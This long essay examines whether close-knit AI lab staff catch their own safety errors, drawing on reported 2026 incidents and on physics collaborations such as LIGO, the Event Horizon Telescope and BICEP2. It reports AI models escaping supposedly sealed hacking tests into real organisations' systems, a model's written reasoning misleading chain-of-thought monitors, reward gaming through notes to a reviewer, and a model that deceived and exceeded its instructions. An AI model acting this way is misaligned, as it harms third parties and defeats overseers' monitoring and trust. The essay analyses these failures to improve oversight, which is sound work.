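A lab could hire from all its competitors and still get people with similar training. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety researchers, who study dangers such as deception and loss of control, with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as social bias. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two, and removing a few of the people who made these links separated the communities much further.

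New staff at a lab that recruits mainly from AI safety have therefore probably written little with people who study everyday harms. They could share blind spots before they meet. For example, a team trained to look for a scheming model might pay less attention to one that flatters lonely users. But co-authorship shows only who has published together. Researchers read papers by people they have never worked with, and co-authors may disagree about a lot. Labs also keep much of their safety work unpublished, so co-authorship data could miss their most important contacts.

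The split may even help. In Zollman's model, separate groups are less likely to abandon the same idea at the same time. Two research communities that rarely meet can preserve different ways of testing an AI model, and a lab could benefit from this, but only if it hires from both.

### One assistant for everybody

Staff with different backgrounds may come to think alike if they all consult the same AI model. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of responding Anthropic staff who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Such large savings suggest that the AI is doing much of the work.

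Suppose Ines's team uses one model to write its tests, search the transcripts and review the final report. Two reviewers who both rely on that model share its blind spots, so their two reviews may provide little more evidence than one. Readers would see two names on the report and have no reason to suspect that the reviews weren't independent.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 volunteers write very short stories to test how shared advice affects people's work. Some could get ideas from an AI model. Readers generally rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were also more like each other. If shared advice affects safety tests in the same way, a manager who judges them one at a time would see the improvement but not the loss of variety.

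Switching between models might help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

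Similar models may also be poor judges of each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. A lab that asks its current model to judge the next one should therefore expect some leniency, even if neither model is scheming. An outside model would be less likely to share the lab's training choices, but one of similar ability may have many of the same weaknesses.

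Most of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, such as exam questions, and researchers have not yet shown that AI assistants make lab staff agree more about safety. An assistant can also add variety. If six people all search transcripts for the word "test", a model that reads every transcript may flag something they miss, such as a company that has no customers. The benefit is greatest when the model's mistakes differ from the team's, and it shrinks as people start to adopt the model's conclusions.

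Even someone who never uses the assistant can pick up its opinions from colleagues who do. Ines's team could guard against this by writing down their own conclusions before any of them consults the model. They could also plant known flaws in a test and compare the ones people miss with the ones the model misses. If the lists match, the model's approval adds little to the team's own.

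## Who has found the labs' safety errors so far

If closeness stops a lab's staff from seeing their own mistakes, outsiders should usually find them. The public record from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's staff discovered that some supposedly sealed tests were open to the internet, but they looked only after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. METR, working from Anthropic's private data, found that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests revealed faults.

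### Tests that everyone thought were sealed

Anthropic regularly tests its models' hacking skills in exercises on isolated machines. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong, in which the machines had internet access. Anthropic had told the models that they had no such access, and staff at both companies believed this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

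On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had reached real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It published an account on 30 July. By then it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

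The error lasted about three months but took one day to find once somebody looked. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and its staff needed only a reason to doubt that the tests were sealed.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August to demand answers. In a second letter, Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, but Anthropic conceded part of it in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring tightening security elsewhere and had overlooked tests, especially those built by partners. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had run.

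The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and it skipped a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling records for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. METR didn't find the incident, but without its investigation the staff might have had no reason to go back to those records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

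Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Meta had also reported similar behaviour in its internal testing, and Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so its staff knew the test environment was not sealed off.

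An internal team at OpenAI saw a warning sign as early as late May, when it observed the company's models communicating without authorisation, according to OpenAI's own report, cited in Casar's letter. Nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI then learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

### From misconfiguration to misalignment

Anthropic also had to explain why its models had attacked real systems. The models might have mistaken their whole environment for a simulation, in which case a properly sealed test would solve most of the problem. Or they might have disregarded signs that it was real, which would be a fault in the models themselves.

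In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. A letter to Congress similarly described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a critic's list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A senior Anthropic researcher publicly called this a mistake that didn't reflect the company's best understanding, and the company later retreated from the letter. In October Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

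The sentence in the letter may be true if read narrowly, because Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents still found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise. But a model can be misaligned in how it pursues a goal that someone has given it. A member of Congress who read the letter would probably have concluded that the models had behaved properly in a badly built test.

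By 31 August the company was describing "two alignment issues" alongside the security failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment went further, judging the behaviour misaligned and withdrawing the July reading. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

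The July interpretation relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. To test it, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

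A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. This is also a reason to be somewhat cautious about the search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed Claude's work.

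Anthropic made the revision, but it is less clear how much outside pressure prompted it. The company's researchers ran the experiments, and it had described some of them to Casar by 24 August. But by then Casar had been asking questions for two weeks, and Anthropic had been in talks with METR about a review since July, so it knew that outsiders would check its interpretation. On 2 September Casar called Anthropic's reply insufficient and asked for the results of the experiments, a complete timeline and METR's full findings. The September assessment included many of those results. The researchers might have reached the same conclusion without pressure, but perhaps later or less publicly.

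The researcher who criticised the letter contradicted his employer about its own conduct, which is some evidence against the idea that loyalty keeps Anthropic's staff quiet. A junior employee might have found this harder.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before each test. It also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements that may turn out to be false. In its own tests, a monitor now blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release audits, because they had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

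### How METR checked Anthropic's speed

In its August risk report, Anthropic also had to judge how much AI was speeding up its own research, because faster progress leaves less time to find faults and prepare safeguards. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

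The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

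In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the company had framed the questions. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR thought the February argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up, and went on to look for one.

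METR's evaluators had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks at the company, between 12 August and 29 October, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

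METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of a public index of model ability. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

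METR's range includes figures below two, so Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true. The private version also shows that whoever wrote it knew the figure might be higher, so this was not clearly a safety error. But the public report omitted the uncertainty in the private one, much as doubts about the O-rings were dropped on their way up NASA's reviews. An outsider could see this only by reading both versions.

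Staff would have found it hard to judge the company's overall rate of progress from their own experience. Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees informally report working about twelve times as fast. But progress also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power stays fixed, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times, and by even more as easy improvements run out. So a researcher who feels ten times faster can't tell from that whether the company is just above or just below its threshold.

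METR still agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Even a lab that correctly judges its current models to be safe can be too slow to recognise how quickly that could change.

Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning and have to take its judgement on trust, though METR, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell the models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, which is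 plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help anyone trying to do the same. METR described which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of what it had seen was open to several interpretations.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's findings may have prompted the change, but Anthropic already had the underlying data and could have been reconsidering anyway. Cotra thinks the company had crossed the threshold before it admitted this.

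Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI found these problems in its own tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

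This looks like a system working as intended. The evidence stopped the launch, unlike in 2025, when the GPT-4o update went out despite testers' unease. The episode may not count as a safety error, because the tests exposed the model's faults before managers acted on a false belief that it was fit to release.

OpenAI had become stricter partly because of its public failure in July. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks. It delayed certain larger training runs for longer while it tightened the safety and security requirements for their environments. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Its managers also had some recent experience with delays. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company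 had expanded its safety testing because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the earlier Astra model. An outside shock may therefore have made the September decision easier, even though insiders found the fault.

OpenAI has not disclosed when its staff first saw the problem or whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. It confirmed the decision on the day The Wall Street Journal reported it, so nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have announced it otherwise.

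### Who had the evidence and who had a reason to look

| What people assumed | Who noticed the problem | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests had no internet access | Anthropic's staff, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months from the earliest incident found in July | Checks before each test and live monitoring |
| The July search had covered all the relevant tests | Anthropic's staff, while gathering records for METR | A few weeks, by which time the incident was about seven months old | A search of 481 million transcripts |
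| The models had honestly believed they were in a simulation | Anthropic's researchers, while Congress and METR were asking questions | About a month, with a full account in September | A finding of misalignment and new tests |
| AI had less than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research | METR, using private data | Under three months | Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra would be fit to release in October | OpenAI's own testers | Unknown, but before release | OpenAI cancelled the release |

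Outsiders rarely found an error without the lab's help. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private estimates only because Anthropic let it read both. In the hacking tests, outsiders contributed even less information. OpenAI's disclosure contained nothing about Anthropic's tests, but it cast doubt on an assumption both companies relied on.

Labs were best at finding their own errors when they already had a test for the fault. OpenAI's staff found deception while measuring for it. Anthropic's staff were measuring how well models could hack, and nobody was taking a measurement that would have shown that the exercise was open to the internet. A lab could get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny with little effort by checking itself for every fault a competitor discloses. Anthropic did this quickly in July. Its speed is slight evidence in favour of a close-knit lab, although good search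 tools would also explain it.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle the question

Most errors that staff catch early probably never become public. Anthropic disclosed two of them months later, when it explained the July incidents in its August post. In February, its staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to game its rewards, and undid three days of training. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and fixed them before using those environments again.

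According to the same post, automated monitors had flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the models went on training in them. This resembles the normalisation that Vaughan described at NASA, though haste could also explain it, since the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Without the July incidents, outsiders might never have heard about the errors that were caught or the ones that were missed.

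Suppose a lab makes 40 errors. Its staff find 36 of them and mention three in public, while outsiders find the other four and publish them all. A public tally would show four errors found by outsiders and three by staff, even though the staff found 90% of them. Errors that nobody had found would also be missing from the tally.

Labs also differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, notes that it disclosed the eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters. METR could not have found an understatement in a report that a lab never wrote, so a tally of errors by lab would count Anthropic's openness against it. The tally might also count one mistake four times, because all four of the company's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.

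None of these cases isolates cohesion as the cause. The error about the sealed tests arose because two companies misunderstood each other, so more contact between their staff would probably have helped. Meta and Google had similar incidents, so an assumption common to the field is a more likely explanation than Anthropic's culture. Anthropic may have chosen the more reassuring wording about its speed to protect its business as much as its self-image. And a good test can evidently work even at a lab where trust is in dispute, since OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra only days before news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The three say their dismissal frightened their colleagues.

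To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to find out whether anyone had doubts before the errors came to light. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity in the tests before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. He says the company's August reply did not address this. METR may be able to find out, because its agreement with Anthropic allows employees to share confidential information with its investigators.

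## Ways of protecting disagreement tested outside AI labs

Physicists regularly face a version of the labs' problem. Hundreds of people with similar training, who all hope for the same discovery, have to decide whether they have made it, and often no one outside the collaboration has an instrument that could check the result. Some collaborations arrange for disagreement in advance, so that it doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to speak up. Psychologists have tested a simpler arrangement, the devil's advocate, and philosophers have asked which remedies that work in simulations should be used on real people.

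### Four pictures of one black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope links radio observatories around the world to work like a single dish almost as wide as the Earth. In 2017 it observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, and two years later the collaboration published the first picture of a black hole. The observatories had sampled so little of the signal that many different pictures fitted the data equally well. The astronomers had to choose among them after years of looking at simulations that showed a black hole as a bright ring around a shadow.

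The collaboration divided its first imaging work among four teams to keep that expectation from determining the picture. According to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the teams worked for seven weeks without discussing their images, or even which stations' data might be poor. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, the standard method in radio astronomy, which builds a picture out of bright points. The other two used newer methods that look for a picture that fits the data and has features such as smoothness. All four pictures showed a ring of about the same diameter, brighter on its southern side. The ring's thickness and the pattern of brightness around it varied a lot, so the astronomers had good reason to trust the ring more than its details.

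Agreement between the teams, like agreement between the listeners on the aircraft carriers, is weaker evidence if a single fault could mislead them all. If there is a 5% chance that a fault in the shared data would lead every team to see a false ring, adding more teams can't bring the risk that they are all wrong below 5%.

The four teams worked from the same processed data and could learn a little about each other's pictures. *Coloring Black Holes* (2026), a study of how the collaboration made its images, points out that a team could revise its picture as often as it liked and see a score for how closely the picture resembled the others'. A low score might have tempted a team to change its picture. According to the collaboration's own paper, the teams submitted their images only after the seven weeks, which would have limited the chance to do so. The methods seem to have been more independent.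 *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) finds that the three imaging programs behind the final picture shared only one assumption, about the total brightness of the region.

The collaboration also tested its methods on problems with known answers. Before the real work began, members practised on artificial data without knowing what picture lay behind it. One of the pictures was a snowman. After the isolated stage, they ran their programs on artificial data from rings, crescents, discs and pairs of points, to check that a program didn't draw a ring when there was none. For one program they tried 37,500 combinations of settings and found 1,572 that did well. A shared expectation could lead four teams to the same wrong picture, but in these tests somebody would notice the error because the correct picture was known.

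Isolation has drawbacks besides the work of three extra teams. Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, warn that keeping only the features every method finds may discard real ones, such as faint structures outside the ring. The collaboration accepted this risk because it mainly feared announcing a ring that didn't exist. A lab looking for signs of danger might prefer to risk false alarms, and follow up something that only one of four teams had found.

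It is also hard to isolate people a second time. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration set up five separate teams, but their members already knew about problems in the data from earlier work. The teams were uncomfortable submitting a single image each, so the organisers asked for three, as *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports. Asking for three may have been an improvement, because a team that has to pick one image can't show how unsure it is.

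Three outside astronomers who reanalysed the M87 data still complained that the collaboration had published too little of it, and had processed it too much, for an independent check. The collaboration released much more in 2022 and called some of it raw data, but the critics said it wasn't raw and asked for the recordings from an earlier stage. Separate teams inside a collaboration can't settle such a dispute, because they all start from the data that the critics distrust.

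### Two detectors at one collider

At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whole experiments compete. ATLAS and CMS are large detectors that record collisions in the same machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Their designers made different choices about almost every part, from the magnets to the particle trackers. Members of one experiment are not supposed to share certain information with the other, though some gets through. In 2012 both experiments announced that they had found the Higgs boson, the last missing particle in the standard theory.

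The best evidence that a second experiment catches errors comes from an older American collider, the Tevatron, which also had two detectors, CDF and DØ. In 2011, CDF reported a bump in its data that could have come from a new particle. DØ followed the same procedure and saw no sign of it. CDF had also reported that about 12% of the muons (a type of particle) in one study began their paths in an unexpected place. DØ found 0.4%, which was indistinguishable from zero. *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (Grannis and Montgomery, 2023) describes these and several similar cases.

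Grannis and Montgomery also explain why CDF's own members might not have been enough to check its results. People inside a collaboration often doubt a new result, but large collaborations like to present a united view, which weakens this internal check. Grannis and Montgomery think the greatest benefit of a second experiment may be having a second group of physicists work on the same problems in their own way, even more than having different equipment. Both worked on DØ, the second Tevatron experiment, and were arguing for a second detector at a new collider, so they had a reason to choose striking examples, but CDF did publish those results and DØ did contradict them.

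Rivalry can also offset the delays that caution causes. DØ once published a rough measurement of a quantity that everyone expected CDF to measure better, and CDF soon published a more precise one. Grannis and Montgomery suspect that the competition made CDF hurry.

However, both experiments can see the same false signal by chance. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS each saw a small excess of events at the same energy, and theorists proposed many particles that might explain it. After the experiments had analysed nearly five times as much data, the excess faded into insignificance, according to Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*. Keeping the experiments separate hadn't prevented the coincidence, but neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, because particle physicists require much stronger evidence than either had. Separate experiments may also share a source of error,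 such as a mistaken theoretical estimate, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes.

The same review describes how a single team can guard against bias from its own hopes. In a blind analysis, physicists choose their methods using simulated data and agree to accept whatever result the real data give. They then can't adjust those methods to strengthen a promising signal. But real data often reveal detector faults that the simulation left out, so teams usually allow themselves to look at part of the data first.

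A second detector is expensive. The planners of the Electron-Ion Collider, a new machine in New York State, have struggled to find money for one detector and have put off the second. An AI lab could separate two evaluation teams much more cheaply, but it would still have to decide whether to spend the extra money on a second team or on improving the first.

### A planted signal

LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as two black holes merging. In 2009 nobody had detected one directly, and earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation with overstated claims. LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo therefore authorised about five people to secretly add false signals to the detectors. They could add several, one or none, and everyone else had to treat any signal as real.

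On 16 September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors recorded a fake signal that looked like a merger. The scientists analysing it did not know it was fake. Over the next six months, hundreds of them searched for equipment faults, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, and argued over every word of a paper. A separate committee checked their work. In March 2011, about 300 people meeting in California and another hundred on a video link voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. The laboratory's director told them after the vote that the signal was fake.

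LIGO counted the exercise as a success because its analysts had found the signal, although they had got its source wrong. They thought it came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, whereas the injection team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. The injection team turned out to have used old software with two errors, which explained both differences. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they easily recovered the right answers.

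But the exercise couldn't test whether the collaboration would reject a false discovery. The team had designed the fake signal to look exactly like a real wave, so the analysts were right to accept it. To test for false alarms, someone would have to plant an equipment fault that produced a wave-like signal and see whether the analysts noticed the difference. In an AI lab, the corresponding tests would be to give staff a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they catch it, and to give them a harmless model with a few suspicious transcripts and see whether they eventually clear it.

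In an earlier test, the team happened to plant the hidden signal while the ground was shaking at the Louisiana observatory. A routine rule threw out data from such periods, so the signal was missing from the main list of events. Someone revealed the answer before the analysts had looked through the discarded data, so no one can know whether they would have found it unaided (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2010). Hidden tests are good at exposing this kind of gap, in which a signal gets lost even though everyone does their job.

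The possibility that the signal was fake also changed how people argued. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO scientists, recall in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that some colleagues were inclined to dismiss the signal because they thought the detectors were too weak, while others badly wanted it to be real. Knowing that it might be a test gave the enthusiasts a reason to doubt it and the sceptics a reason to take it seriously. People could question the signal without seeming disloyal, because the leadership had told everyone it might be fake.

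In September 2015 LIGO detected a real gravitational wave. The scientists reused their checklist from 2010, and Kanner and Weinstein remember a surprising calm. They credit the earlier exercise for that calm, though the detectors were also far better and the signal was very clear. No similar collaboration went without a drill, so LIGO's experience can't be compared with one that did.

The drawback was that staff spent half a year doing exhausting work on a signal that wasn't real. Planted signals can also cause confusion much later if people keep poor records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) used modern software to search LIGO's old data and found what appeared to be a merger of two neutron stars from 2007. They calculated that noise would produce such a strong signal less than once in a billion years. The signal turned out to be a test that was missing from the public list.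 When a real gravitational wave arrived in 2015, the staff first asked whether it was another drill, and they quickly ruled this out by checking a secret record of planted signals. An AI lab that plants false warnings needs a similar record, or its staff may dismiss a real warning as an exercise.

### The BICEP2 announcement

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. The evidence was a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) of the oldest light in the sky. Dust in our own galaxy can produce the same pattern. The team used several models to estimate the dust's effect and concluded that it was far too small to explain the pattern.

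The evidence for that conclusion was weak. Dust and ancient gravitational waves produce patterns whose brightness changes differently with frequency, but BICEP2 observed at only one frequency. Nobody had yet published a good map of polarised dust in that part of the sky. For one of its models, the team had copied a map from a conference slide shown by scientists working on Planck, a European satellite.

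Within two months, outside physicists including Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel had rechecked the dust estimates and argued that the team had probably underestimated how strongly the dust polarises light, and that dust alone might account for the signal. In September the Planck scientists published measurements showing substantial dust in the patch that BICEP2 had observed. The two teams then combined the more sensitive maps from BICEP2 and its successor at the South Pole with Planck's measurements at several frequencies, which made it possible to identify the dust. Early in 2015 they reported that, once they had allowed for dust, no significant evidence of the waves remained.

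*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* concludes that the claim needed to hold up under different assumptions about dust, and that without Planck the mistake might have lasted a long time. The Event Horizon Telescope's imaging group had this episode in mind when it planned its own precautions. However, four isolated teams would not have caught BICEP2's mistake if they had all used the same estimates of dust. A planted signal wouldn't have helped either, because the telescope worked well and the pattern was real, but the team was wrong about what had caused it.

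BICEP2's mistake came to light quickly because the team published enough for outsiders to identify the doubtful assumption, and the rival Planck team had the measurement that could test it and was willing to share its data. The public announcement made the mistake embarrassing, since newspapers around the world had reported the discovery. If the BICEP2 team had asked the Planck scientists for a joint analysis first, it would have avoided the embarrassment but risked losing the credit.

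### Assigned critics and real ones

Few organisations can afford a rival satellite. A cheaper option is to ask one member of a group to play devil's advocate by arguing against whatever the others favour. Janis recommended something similar to protect against groupthink. Two experiments compared these assigned critics with authentic dissenters, who actually hold the view they argue for.

In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups that included a person who sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the advocate, in which the group either didn't know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate rejected it. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups with any of the three. Even an advocate who was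 known to believe the argument did worse, which suggests that assigning someone to disagree makes the disagreement less effective.

In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. They asked each person which option they preferred in a decision, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers recorded whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its first choice. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than the devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

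These experiments were short, and the participants had no career at stake. The second measured what information people looked for, not whether they decided correctly. But the results agree, and it is easy to see why. Suppose the leader of Ines's team asks a colleague to argue that their 2,000 clean trials are misleading. The others can treat the argument as a formality and release the model. If Tomasz really believes that the trials are misleading, he will know which awkward question to ask next and will keep asking it.

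Nobody can order authentic dissent. A manager has to find people who already disagree, for instance by collecting written opinions before a meeting, and then tolerate them. A sincere critic may be wrong, and will be harder to stop than someone assigned to argue the other side. LIGO's secret injections of fake signals avoided this difficulty by giving hundreds of people a real reason for doubt without requiring any of them to hold an unpopular opinion.

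### Which remedies are practical and fair

In 2023 the philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor reviewed the known ways of promoting transient diversity, including most of the modelled remedies for settling too early, and asked which would be practical and ethical for real scientists.

They reject a general cut in communication. Scientists want to share their results and have many ways to do it, and cutting conferences or slowing journals would delay progress on easy questions for almost no benefit. If contact fell too far, the field might split into camps. They make an exception for temporary isolation like that of the Event Horizon Telescope's teams. This exception has some experimental support, since breaks in contact helped volunteers find better routes between cities.

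Some of the other remedies work in models because somebody behaves badly. In one of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, which still listens to everyone. The marginalised group becomes more likely to reach the truth because it sees all the evidence, while the dominant group has less to go on and keeps trying different options for longer. Nobody could recommend this, because the ignored group loses credit for its work and the dominant group may never learn from it. In another version, a company gains the same advantage by reading public research while keeping its own results secret, so it benefits from everyone else's longer search.

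Wu and O'Connor also decline to encourage stubbornness or confirmation bias, although small amounts of either help simulated groups. Nobody knows how to give scientists just the right amount, and too much leads to lasting division. Instead they favour three policies:

- Funding bodies should coordinate research, giving most of their money to the most promising ideas and setting some aside for the rest. They could protect unpopular work with long grants, or use a lottery to choose among good proposals when experts disagree.
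- Scientific communities should recruit people from more varied backgrounds and pay more attention to researchers whose work colleagues tend to overlook.
- Governments should require companies to share their research, perhaps after a period in which only the company can use it.

Each of these has drawbacks too. A scientist who takes the unpopular project is less likely to discover anything, so Wu and O'Connor suggest extra rewards for taking that risk. Doctors can't ethically give patients a treatment they believe is worse just to keep a theory alive. Companies may do less research if they have to share it. Businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States, so public funders can influence only part of it.

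The case for the three policies comes mostly from simulations and ethical argument, with some evidence that scientists overlook marginalised colleagues. It is weaker than the evidence against devil's advocates, which comes from watching real groups. But the first policy might work better in a company than in the universities Wu and O'Connor had in mind, where, as they point out, nobody can tell an academic what to study. The head of a lab can assign work, and could pay Tomasz to spend a month on the approach that everyone else has dropped.

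### When disagreement lasts too long

People who keep testing a bad idea have less time for better ones. Others may also exploit their disagreement. Wu and O'Connor cite tobacco companies, which funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A lab with a commercial reason to delay a decision could likewise keep asking for more studies.

Limited contact and stubbornness can each protect a group, but in 2010 Zollman warned that the two together may slow learning so much that the group hardly ever agrees. In the example of the four researchers choosing between methods A and B, suppose B is actually worse and finds only 40% of the flaws. An average week of ten trials then cuts a researcher's odds that B is better by a little more than half. If Petra starts out 80% sure that B is better and sees only her own results, she gives up on it after two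 average weeks. If she starts out 99.9% sure, she needs nine weeks, or three if two colleagues are also testing B and share all their results with her.

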